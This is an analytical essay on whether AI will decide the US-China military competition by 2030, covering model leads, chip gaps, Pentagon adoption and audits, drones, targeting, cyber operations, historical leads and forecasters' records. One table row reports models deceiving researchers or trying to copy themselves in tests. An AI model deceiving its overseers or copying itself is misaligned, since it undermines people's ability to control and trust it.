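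A laboratory can only distil a model it can query, so distillation should help a follower stay close behind the best public models but not overtake them. A leader can therefore protect its best model by not releasing it. Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place liaison staff in AI companies and have exclusive use of any breakthrough for a time before its public release. This would give the armed forces a head start even if the companies' own lead stayed the same. But the companies would lose sales during the delay, and a few months' head start would only help with things an army can put to use that quickly.

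A rival that steals a model's weights gets the whole model, even if nobody outside the company has seen it, and can wipe out a two-year lead in an afternoon. The rival still needs chips to run the model, and with a tenth of the owner's computing power, it could run about a tenth as many copies.

Ideas also reach rivals without theft. Followers can learn from a published paper which of several approaches worked and skip the failed experiments. Engineers who change jobs take know-how that isn't in any paper. Just hearing that a rival has solved a problem can persuade a laboratory to keep trying. These routes are slower than theft, but a country can't easily close them without slowing its own researchers. American companies also borrow from China. Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to ChinAI.

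### How a lead could grow

A side with more chips has an advantage even when the models are equal. RAND suggests thinking of AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends on the computing power available. If the United States has ten times China's computing power, it can run about ten times as many, including for AI research. They would surely do more useful work than China's, but not ten times as much, since many of them would need the same data or have to wait for the same experiment.

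The United States also leads in spending. Its four biggest cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

Automated research could turn these advantages into a longer lead. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its progress doubles in speed while the follower's stays the same. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old rate and the follower one, so the lead has grown from six months to 18. If the follower also speeds up, by half, it ends the year 12 months behind at the old rate. At its new speed it would cover that distance in eight months, so the lead has grown by only two months.

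So far there is little sign of the first outcome. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled since October 2025, yet in August 2026 American experts still thought China was at most about six months behind. Chinese laboratories may have sped up too, with the help of American models. It is also possible that Anthropic's acceleration is smaller than it looks, or that its best results are in models that outsiders can't compare.

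The chip gap may also take time to have an effect. Developers will use many of the chips made in 2026 to train models that come out in 2027 or later, so Anthropic could be right that American companies are about to pull away. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories fear this too, though they have a reason to say so because they want to buy American chips. If the United States really adds 20 times as much compute as China in 2026 and Chinese models are still six months behind at the end of 2027, it will be hard to argue that chips alone can produce a commanding lead.

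### What a lead in months is worth

A lead of a given number of months gives a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every D months, a leader that is L months ahead can do tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as its rival can.

| Lead | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
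| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |

Recent estimates of the doubling time are close to four months, and the average since 2019 is close to seven. If the doubling time is four months, the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would amount to a factor of between 8 and 64. The lead that the United States probably has now would amount to a factor of about three.

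A longer horizon matters when it takes a model past the length of some useful job, so this does not mean that one army would be 64 times as strong as the other. If the leader's model can handle 96-hour tasks and the follower's can handle 12-hour tasks, both can probably break into a network that would take a skilled person ten hours, but only the leader's can break into one that would take 50.

The factor also covers only software tasks, while a military result also depends on weapons, trained crews and the enemy's countermeasures. Faster progress doesn't give the leader more time to act either. A follower 12 months behind gains each new ability 12 months after the leader, whether the gap in task length is threefold or eightfold.

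### What gap would support an early decision

If the lead stays at about six months, the competition is less likely to be decided by 2030. If a system takes more than six months to field, the rival will have an equivalent model before the leader's forces can use their own. A cyberattack might be an exception, because the leader could launch it at once.

The claim would look much stronger if China's lag passed a year during 2027 and kept growing, on long tasks and cyber operations as well as on popular tests. It would also be stronger if Chinese laboratories repeatedly failed to match a restricted American model within a year of learning what it could do. Washington and Beijing would also have to keep large numbers of American chips out of China, and American drone production would have to catch up unless the plan for winning didn't depend on drones.

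If Chinese models matched each American release within three or four months, despite China having far fewer chips, that would suggest the American lead was shrinking. So would shipments of a million or more H200s to China, or Chinese memory production growing faster than Epoch expects. China could then take the lead in models as well as drones, but it would need a large lead to decide the competition early, and no estimate shows it close to one.

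## How fast AI models become fielded military power

If American models are about six months ahead of China's, the lead matters most for applications that the armed forces can field within six months. Anthropic says a government can put some new abilities to military use in "weeks, not years". In 2026 the US military started using some AI software within months of its release, but it also took most of a year to give its office staff a chatbot that the public had used since 2022.

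### From a working model to a fielded one

After a company finishes a model, an armed force may have to complete up to eight steps to field it. A contract or a demonstration does not count as fielding.

| Step | What has to happen | What software can do to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The military gets legal permission and a copy of the model or a connection to it | Very little |
| Security approval | Officials decide that the system can handle sensitive data | Draft and check the paperwork |
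| Data connection | Engineers link the model to sensors, maps and records | Write the connecting code, though it can't make an office share its data |
| Testing | Testers measure how well the system works in realistic conditions | Run simulations before live trials |
| Training | Operators learn to use the system and when to distrust it | Act as a tutor, though people still need practice |
| Changed procedures | Commanders rewrite plans and decide who does what | Draft the new procedures |
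| Production | Factories build any drones, sensors or computers the system needs | Improve designs and factory schedules |
| Supply | Units receive spare parts, batteries and ammunition | Predict what units will need |

An update to existing software can skip most of this. If a unit already uses an approved program on its own computers, it might field a better model in three weeks, with two weeks for tests and one for installation.

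A new kind of drone needs all eight steps. Suppose contracts take three months, approval and testing together take nine, and production takes 18, while crews train and commanders revise their plans during production. The total is 30 months. If AI halves the time for everything except production, the total falls to 24 months.

The Pentagon is trying to speed up security approval. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department is testing AI agents on part of the paperwork a program needs before it can run on military networks. Stanley is the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

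Data can be harder, because some delays come from offices that don't want to share it, and better software alone would not remove that resistance. A May 2021 Pentagon memorandum told the armed services to keep catalogues of their data. In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, Hegseth had to order them to hand over whatever catalogues they had. He gave officials seven days to justify any refusal of a data request from Stanley's office.

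### What the January 2026 deadlines produced

Hegseth, who believes speed will win a long race, wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release. The best public test of that goal is GenAI.mil, a website where the department's three million staff can use commercial chatbots. It opened with Google's Gemini in December 2025, a month before he issued his strategy.

Other chatbots took much longer to arrive. Hegseth said in January that Elon Musk's Grok would join the site, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. The Pentagon announced ChatGPT on 9 February, as MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reported, and OpenAI later planned a July launch. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that staff got both on 31 August, for unclassified work only. That was 203 days after the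 ChatGPT announcement. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that months of security testing came before the launch.

This probably overstates the delay for future models, because connecting a new supplier is harder than installing that supplier's next version. Now that ChatGPT is approved, an update might reach the site in weeks. The Pentagon could make the target easy to check by publishing each model's release date and the date its staff got access.

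The six-month deadline for project demonstrations is harder to judge. People were already using GenAI.mil, one of Hegseth's seven projects, before he set the deadline. Another project, Agent Network, is meant to help commanders manage battles, and Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The project leaders report each month to the deputy secretary, so outsiders have little evidence of what they had demonstrated by 9 July. Even a successful demonstration would leave most of the steps in the table unfinished.

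### What the use of GenAI.mil shows

Staff adopted the chatbots quickly. In May 2026, Emil Michael said about 1.5 million people in the department were using AI, up from around 80,000 a year earlier (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by early July.

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave the same total on 22 September and said about half a million people used the site nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). That same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more users in a single week than Mazol had given for the site's whole history. The officials may have been counting different things, so neither total deserves much weight.

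Half a million near-daily users would be about one in six of the department's staff. That is impressive after nine months and shows that a huge military can adopt software quickly when the software needs no new equipment and threatens nobody's authority.

Most of this is office work, though. BGR reported that early users liked GenAI.mil for writing memos, making slides and drafting award nominations, but some doubted its military value. Officials have boasted of using it to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). The Pentagon also intends its version of ChatGPT for planning and logistics, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Better logistics could matter a great deal in a war, but we can't tell from the number of users whether supplies are moving any faster.

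Mazol said the department still planned to bring frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks through the same effort. Stanley worried about computing power. "We don't have the capacity," he said, and he wanted staff to use smaller models where they were good enough. America's large lead in chips evidently doesn't guarantee its armed forces all the computing power they want.

### What the auditors found

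On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's "responsible AI" work. The office in charge had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan.

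A council set up to share lessons about AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they ran into problems during that time that more collaboration could have eased.

GAO also surveyed ten of more than 300 AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Officials on six projects had found risks in using the systems in operations, and officials on four said their requirements did not follow the responsible-AI principles, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment.

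Ten projects can't represent all 300, some were at an early stage, and finding a risk may just mean that the testing worked. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because Hegseth's plan to improve systems through early use works only if somebody notices when they fail.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staff shortage and give its Responsible AI Council a charter. An older recommendation, to put someone in charge of identifying the department's AI workforce and set a timetable, is still open, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. GAO also asked the department, in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, to require its officials to collect lessons from buying AI. All these problems slow adoption, and a more capable model alone would not fix them.

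### The dispute with Anthropic

Politics can delay a model that is technically ready. In December 2025, officials said Claude would soon join GenAI.mil. Anthropic's models were already running on classified networks, so the company had experience with the strictest approvals.

The dispute over Anthropic's usage restrictions ended that plan. When the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, it also told staff to remove the company's products from all national security systems. In late August 2026 a federal judge called the designation and the Pentagon's other actions against the company "illegal and baseless", Vincent reports. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on GenAI.mil a few days later, but Claude was still missing, more than eight months after officials had said it was coming.

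The Pentagon had other suppliers, so it did not lose eight months of AI progress. But to replace a model, engineers have to connect the new one and test the whole system again, and users have to learn its weaknesses. Hegseth's strategy calls for systems built from parts that any supplier can replace, which would make such disputes less damaging.

By most estimates, an eight-month delay is longer than the American lead over China. A company's refusal or a minister's anger could therefore cancel that lead for one military use, even if the company's model remained the best in the world.

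### Drones and other hardware

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and vessels within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 the Pentagon had received hundreds, according to press reports. Some of the drones were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to make in quantity. Officials also had trouble finding software that could control drones from different manufacturers together.

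Better AI might help with that last problem. Replicator was also quick by Pentagon standards, since it had at least some weapons two years after its announcement.

Major weapons take far longer. In its annual review, published in July 2026, GAO found that the costliest programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The headline of Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) wrongly presents this total delivery time as a delay. GAO repeated the 12-year average in *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, and called it too slow to keep up with technology. At that pace, a weapon begun in 2026 would arrive in 2038.

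The average is a poor guide to small drones, since it includes aircraft, warships and satellites. The Pentagon also has a fast track meant to produce something usable within five years. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. Some have ended without producing anything to field, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*, a summary of the July review. Of 48 programmes GAO assessed, 40 had lost staff or were struggling to hire and keep them.

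The Navy's MQ-25 Stingray, an unmanned carrier-based aircraft, is two and a half years behind schedule for initial operational use. The armed services began rewriting their purchasing rules in 2025. GAO found that their plans included some good practices but did not fully include others, such as developing weapons in small steps and letting managers make trade-offs.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring drones and other robotic systems into all the armed forces. It is the first new military command since Space Command in 2019 (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). The Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, up from $226 million this year (The National, *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones*, 2026).

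That is about 240 times as much money. If a drone and its equipment cost $50,000, a tenth of the request would pay for more than 100,000 of them. But Congress has to approve the money, and factories have to be able to make the drones.

Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that two interim leaders will guide the command in its first year while the Pentagon chooses a four-star commander. Hegseth wants it to have powers similar to those of an armed service. A senior officer with those powers and a budget could be better placed to make reluctant units change how they fight, which money alone can't do.

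### Adaptation in Ukraine

Ukraine provides the best evidence that a force can change its weapons in weeks. The Korea Times reports that drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties. When Russian jamming blocks one radio frequency, Ukrainian developers can change the radio or the software and soon get the new version to the front.

Anthropic cites this experience to support its claim, but those weeks are the time it took to improve a weapon that troops already used. Ukraine had the pilots, workshops and supply routes in place, and had built much of that system during years of war. It could also test each change against the real enemy almost immediately, which neither the United States nor China can do in peacetime.

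Ding thinks people have exaggerated AI's part in these drones, and he adds in ChinAI that developers have many problems to solve before AI drones can work at scale. The casualty figure doesn't contradict him, because people still fly most of the drones. One successful way to counter jamming, controlling the drone through a long fibre-optic cable, needs no AI. Still, the cheap guidance modules described earlier greatly increased the share of drones that reached their targets. AI is one useful improvement among many in Ukraine, and developers can add it quickly to a drone that already works.

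In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at several air bases with 117 drones it had smuggled nearby in trucks. Its security service said some drones used AI to keep flying when they lost their signal. The attack took hours, but Ukraine had spent more than 18 months preparing it. Faster software would have done little to shorten the work of hiding the drones and positioning the trucks.

By the autumn of 2026, more than four years of rapid adaptation had not ended the war in Ukraine or given either side a decisive victory. Russia copies successful ideas and finds countermeasures, so an advantage from a new drone may last only until the other side adapts.

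### Targeting in the war against Iran

AI-assisted targeting reached American forces much sooner than a major weapon would have. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017, and by the end of the year its software was analysing drone footage in the Middle East. Maven has since become a much broader targeting system, and Harper reported in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel used it. Maven took about eight months to reach its first users and several more years to spread through the military, and either period could be cited as its "fielding time".

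In the first 38 days of the 2026 campaign against Iran, American forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day. That is about a third of the 1,000 a day that Steckler's official said Maven could handle without Claude, and far below the 5,000 with it.

This suggests that for most of the campaign, the number of strikes probably depended more on the supply of aircraft and munitions, or of targets worth hitting, than on targeting software. But the average could hide a much busier first few days, when speed matters most because the enemy has had less time to move its weapons. Claude might also have helped officers choose better targets, and a count of strikes wouldn't show that.

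Steckler found that the strikes brought no strategic success. This is unsurprising, because destroying more targets doesn't force a government to accept defeat. A state can lose thousands of buildings and launchers and keep fighting, or wait for the attacker to run short of missiles. A faster targeting system can therefore improve each day's strikes without making the campaign succeed.

### Cyber operations

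Cyber operations provide the strongest support for Anthropic's claim. By August 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Claude Mythos to look for weaknesses in rivals' networks, at most about four months after selected partners first got the model.

An intelligence agency can skip most of the steps that delay other forces. It needs no new factory, and it already has skilled staff and information about foreign networks. It can also discard a model's failed attempts.

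The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk for much of this time. The NSA was using Anthropic's technology for some of the department's most sensitive work while another part of the department was trying to remove the company's products. This suggests that a government will work around a political dispute when it wants a capability badly enough.

The reports describe tests and searches for weaknesses. To carry out an attack, the agency would also need access to the right system, permission to act and a good idea of what the attack would do. It might prefer to keep its access for spying, since an attack would reveal it.

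Defenders can use AI too. Ding is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders, and he notes that Mythos found many of the systems at Firefox's maker, Mozilla, relatively well protected. If China had a similar model six months later, it could find and repair many of the same flaws. To turn a cyber lead into a lasting military advantage, the United States would probably have to use it together with other forces before then.

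China's government might also get early access to such discoveries. Chinese rules require companies to report some software vulnerabilities to the authorities, but Ding says it is unclear whether those rules would make an AI laboratory share an ability like Mythos's.

### How fast China's military adopts AI

China has no public equivalent of GAO, so evidence about the PLA comes mostly from contracts and from what Chinese specialists write. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. The PLA was buying AI to analyse intelligence, predict when equipment would need repair and guide autonomous vehicles. The researchers estimated that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI.

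The same centre's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but many smaller civilian companies and universities also won work. The two studies used different collections of records, so the higher number here doesn't show that the PLA's purchases grew eightfold. Both studies do show that the PLA has been trying to buy civilian technology for years.

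China can also produce demonstrations quickly. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had in February unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology, weeks after DeepSeek released its best-known model. Researchers in Xi'an claimed that a DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. But a newly unveiled vehicle is at about the same stage as one of Hegseth's demonstrations, and the 48 seconds doesn't include the time a brigade would take to act on the assessment.

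Chinese specialists complain about many of the problems GAO found in the United States. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of their articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found worries about poor data, unreliable communications and the difficulty of testing AI for war. The PLA's newspapers have long criticised officers for the "five incapables", which include being unable to judge a situation or make operational decisions. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent combat data for training AI.

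Some of this criticism may be meant to win funding or to show loyalty to Xi's demands for reform, but it is consistent with Ding's finding that China's military uses civilian technology less efficiently. However, China's advantage in drone production could help it field new uses of AI faster when they require large numbers of machines.

None of this shows that either military is consistently faster. America's failures are easier to find because GAO publishes them, while Chinese arms makers publicize their demonstrations to attract customers.

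### Fielding times that would favour each position

The view that whoever builds superintelligence first will win before 2030 is right only if forces can be fielded very quickly. If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2027, its owner would have about two years to build and field everything it needed to defeat a nuclear power. If a rival were six months behind and fielded forces just as quickly, the owner would also have only about six months to use its forces before the rival had equivalent ones. Some cyber tools might be ready in time, but drones and interceptors would have to be produced far faster than in Replicator, which took two years to deliver hundreds of drones.

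If most useful military AI takes one to three years to field, the adoption race could matter more than the race between laboratories, but only if one side remains much faster. If the United States took one year and China took three, American forces would field equivalent AI two years earlier, even if the two countries' models were equal. Neither side would gain an advantage from adoption if both took two years.

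If whole forces took ten years or more to reorganise, that would support the view that the competition lasts decades, even if individual programs reached users in weeks. The 12-year average for major weapons fits this view, and the near-daily use of GenAI.mil by half a million people is at most weak evidence against it. The view would be much harder to defend if by 2029 the new command had changed how ordinary units across the armed forces fight.

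Whether rivals can block a decisive win depends on how quickly the leader can field a new capability and how quickly the defender can counter it. If ocean sensors took five years to build and the defender needed two years to counter them, the defender could keep its submarines safe. But if the leader could field an attack on nuclear command networks in one month and the defender needed a year to find and replace the faulty systems, the defender's deterrent could be unreliable for 11 months.

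## How earlier deadlines and military leads turned out

Great powers have gained large military leads before and held them for years without ending the rivalry. Anyone who expects AI to decide the military competition by 2030 is predicting a different outcome, in which one side gains a large lead and wins with it before the other recovers. Officials have also often named a year by which a rival would catch up or attack. Those dates were often wrong, sometimes because the rival did so sooner.

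### Three leads that looked decisive

Britain completed the battleship HMS Dreadnought in December 1906. It had ten 12-inch guns, when most battleships had four, and its turbines made it faster than any other battleship. Germany put its first comparable ship into service in October 1909, so Britain's lead lasted just under three years. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal for the bigger ships, which took until the summer of 1914.

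The new design also hurt Britain, which had far more of the older battleships than anyone else. Those ships had all become second-rate, so Germany needed fewer new ships to catch up. Britain stayed ahead because it had more money and more shipyards. When the First World War began, Britain had about three dreadnoughts for every two of Germany's, enough to keep the German fleet mostly in port. Germany turned to submarines, and in 1917 it came close to cutting off Britain's supplies.

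The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for a little over four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. For much of that time it could not have fought a large nuclear war. It had 13 bombs in 1947, and a team of dozens needed about two days to assemble one. By the end of 1949, after its monopoly had ended, it had about 170.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon expected that a planned nuclear attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. Stalin relied on that army while his scientists built a bomb, with help from spies inside the American project. He blockaded West Berlin in 1948, although fear of the bomb may have kept him from shooting down the aircraft that supplied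 the city. The bomb helped end the war with Japan, but the competition with the Soviet Union lasted another four decades.

The longest lead was the American one in precision strike, the ability to find distant targets and hit them with guided weapons. This lead became obvious in the Gulf War of 1991. China fielded a ballistic missile designed to hit aircraft carriers in about 2010, and Russia fired long-range cruise missiles from ships into Syria in 2015. The United States therefore led for roughly 20 years without a close rival.

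China used that time to prepare. It changed its military strategy in 1993 to plan for high-technology war, and later built missiles that could threaten American ships and bases. Weaker opponents made themselves hard to target. Serbian forces used decoys against NATO aircraft in 1999, and insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan lived among civilians. The United States had overthrown both countries' governments within about two months of attacking each, but the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

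Sam White of the US Army War College gives rough figures for ground forces in the college's online journal, War Room. Around 2000, an army calculator gave an American tank battalion a 63% advantage over one with Soviet T-80 tanks. By 2016, it put American and Russian armoured brigades within 5% of each other, and an American rocket battalion had gone from 31% ahead of a Soviet one to 40% behind a newer Russian one. White admits that comparing units over so many years "isn't clean". Russia's heavy losses in Ukraine since 2022 also suggest that such scores leave out much of what makes an army effective.

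All three leads were much longer than American AI models' lead of about six months over China's. That is a reason to doubt that the competition will be decided early, but only if a month's lead matters about as much as it used to. At the tenfold speed-up that Aschenbrenner expects, Britain's three-year lead would correspond to less than four months, although Germany would still have needed time to dig its canal.

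None of the leaders tried to use its advantage to disarm its main rival, so these cases can't show that such an attempt would have failed. But the American nuclear monopoly shows how a leader can run out of time. It lasted four years, and the United States spent most of them building enough bombs to make it useful, while the Soviet Union developed its own bomb.

### The Soviet bomb and the missile gap

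On 1 July 1949, American intelligence officials estimated that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, but that mid-1953 was the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested one 59 days later. The CIA repeated these dates on 20 September, three weeks after the test, while American scientists were still working out from air samples what had happened.

The most probable date was almost four years too late, and even the earliest was about ten months late. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had thought the Soviets might need 20 years, partly because he believed they had too little uranium. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, were much closer when they told the government in September 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years.

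The officials were trying to estimate how far behind a secretive rival was. Today's estimates of China's lag in AI face the same difficulty, especially if Chinese companies do not release their best models. Doubting near dates can be dangerous, because a government that relied on the July 1949 estimate would have thought it had at least a year to prepare when it had less than two months.

American intelligence made the opposite mistake a decade later. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour. An intelligence estimate of August 1958 projected that the Soviet Union would have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the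 United States was ahead.

The forecasters had reasoned largely from what Soviet factories could produce, but the Soviet government chose to deploy very few of its first long-range missiles, which were clumsy and expensive. Forecasts about AI can go wrong in the same way, because China might be able to put nearly all its chips into one superintelligence project and still choose not to.

### Two warnings from 2021

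Some urgent claims are almost impossible to check. White wrote in about 2018 that the US Army's approach to AI over "the coming few years" would set the stage for the next thirty years. Those few years have passed, but nobody can judge the prediction until the late 2040s.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, chose a date that is easier to check. In March 2021 it urged the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. For the armed forces, this meant that troops should have basic digital skills, and the software and computing to use AI throughout their training, exercises and operations.

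The Pentagon met a small part of this goal in December 2025, when it opened GenAI.mil. But staff used the site mainly for office work, and GAO's recommendation on the AI workforce was still open a year later. Overall, the Pentagon missed the goal, as it later missed Replicator's target of thousands of drones. The 2025 goal was a reasonable planning target, but the United States did not lose the competition by missing it, and its companies still had the best models in 2026.

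Nicolas Chaillan, the US Air Force's first chief software officer, resigned over the slow pace of change. He then told the Financial Times in October 2021 that the United States had no "fighting chance" against China in 15 to 20 years and that it was "already a done deal". That puts the deadline between 2036 and 2041, so the forecast can't have failed yet.

Chaillan's claim in 2021 that the AI competition was already settled looks wrong. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and American companies have led in models and chips since then. He has a better case on drones, and the auditors' findings suggest that the bureaucracy he complained about is still slow.

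### Taiwan and the year 2027

In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told senators that the threat to Taiwan was "manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years", or by March 2027. A threat can exist without an invasion, but many people took the "Davidson window", as this period became known, as a prediction of when an invasion would happen.

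The date soon merged with China's own military target for 2027. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Xi had told his forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. Many people who repeated the date left out that qualification.

In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, American intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. This is good evidence that China has not chosen 2027 as the year for a war, although the agencies could be wrong and plans can change. Davidson's six-year period also still had more than two months left at the end of 2026.

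General Mike Minihan, who led the US Air Force's transport command, gave a more precise warning in early 2023, writing that his gut told him the United States would fight China in 2025. The two countries did not go to war that year.

### Aschenbrenner's two records

Aschenbrenner made many predictions in June 2024 about technology and government action. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) compares them with events up to 21 May 2026. The comparison is one commentator's judgement, but most of the items are easy to check. The table below lists the main ones, with Aschenbrenner's central military claim added at the end.

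| Subject | What he expected | What had happened | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Models would improve greatly by thinking for longer | OpenAI released o1 within months, and other companies followed | Right |
| Technical | AI would master GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, within "the next generation or two" | The top score rose from 60% to 94.3% | Right |
| Technical | Power would limit American data centres, and companies would turn to natural gas | Meta ordered ten gas plants for one site | Right |
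| Technical | The planned methods of keeping AI under control would probably work | Some models deceived researchers or tried to copy themselves in tests | Doubtful |
| National security | The US government would absorb the leading laboratories by 2027 or 2028 | They were still separate private companies | Open, with little sign of it |
| National security | Washington would tighten chip controls | It loosened them | Wrong so far |
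| National security | Democracies would form a coalition to build AGI | The United States made commercial deals with individual countries | Not met |
| National security | China would steal the key algorithms unless laboratories improved their security | China stayed close, largely through published ideas and its own research | Partly right, but probably wrong about the method |
| National security | Superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage | Nobody had built one | Untested |

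His technical forecasts did well, apart from his optimism about controlling AI. Some were less impressive than they look, because readers of industry analysis could have made similar forecasts. His national-security forecasts did badly, although several have until 2028 or later to come true.

The scorecard is a little unfair to Aschenbrenner because it mixes his forecasts with his advice. He wanted the democracies to form a coalition, but a government's decision to ignore that advice doesn't count against his forecasting. His prediction of a national AI project is a fairer test. Since May 2026, the government has set up a task force and signed a voluntary accord with AI companies, but it has not taken them over.

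He was also wrong about Chinese chips, at least so far. In Situational Awareness he gave China a "very reasonable chance" of making adequate AI chips at large scale within a few years. Two years later, Huawei's output was still a small fraction of Nvidia's. He had overestimated both China's strength and, in forecasting tighter controls, how hard Washington would try to hold China back.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* explains the difference between his technical and policy records by the kind of process he was predicting. Computing power and test scores follow fairly steady trends, which he extended, while government policy depends on elections, officials and bargaining. This explanation seems right, though nine predictions are too few to prove it. His technical successes are therefore a reason to take his arrival date seriously, but much weaker evidence for his predictions about what armies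 and governments will do afterwards.

### Whether Amodei's date moved

In ChinAI, Ding asks why Amodei's date changed from 2026 to 2028. This is partly because Amodei never gave 2026 as the only year. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* reports that in October 2024 he also said powerful AI might take "much longer". In January 2025, his *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* called it "most likely to happen in 2026-2027".

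He was less confident elsewhere. The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025) quotes him as saying in Davos, "I don't know if it'll be 2027", although its headline gives that year. A statement Anthropic published after an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 uses "possibly" in place of his earlier "most likely".

Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes 2028 as the time "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived". This wording allows for arrival before 2028, so if the systems arrived in November 2027, both this statement and the one from January 2025 would be correct.

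Amodei's other statements in 2026 suggest a small delay. In January he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if AI's current trends continued for "only a year or two longer", which would mean between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The middle of that period is about December 2027, while the middle of Amodei's original range, 2026 to 2027, is the start of 2027. His estimate therefore moved back by about a year in the 17 months between the two essays. If powerful AI were always two years away, as Ding jokes, the estimate would have moved back by 17 months. The comparison is rough, because Amodei gave no probabilities and the June statement depended on the trends continuing. His original forecast also hasn't failed, because its range runs until the end of 2027.

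Amodei made another prediction in January 2025 that is more relevant to the military competition. He thought several companies, including DeepSeek, could build good reasoning models only because the method was new and still cheap to use, and he expected this to "rapidly cease to be true" as the cost rose. He judged then that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older.

The gap he expected had not opened by August 2026. He could attribute this to loopholes in US chip controls and to Chinese companies copying American models through distillation. But if a lead depends on closing every such loophole, it is less secure than he suggested.

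His advice on chips doesn't depend much on when powerful AI arrives. In a footnote to his January 2026 essay, he says he would oppose selling chips to China even if powerful AI were much further away. He thinks China will eventually make its own chips, so controls can hold it back for a few years at most. In another footnote, he says many of powerful AI's effects on society may come a few years after the technology. His forecast of when it will arrive therefore doesn't imply that he expects the military competition to be over soon afterwards.

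In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked companies to slow down because AI had begun to advance much faster that summer. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If companies agree and those levels arrive in 2029, the delay won't show that his earlier forecasts were wrong.

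### How far to trust the record

Three leads are a very small sample. Even if each had a 50% chance of settling its competition, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none did.

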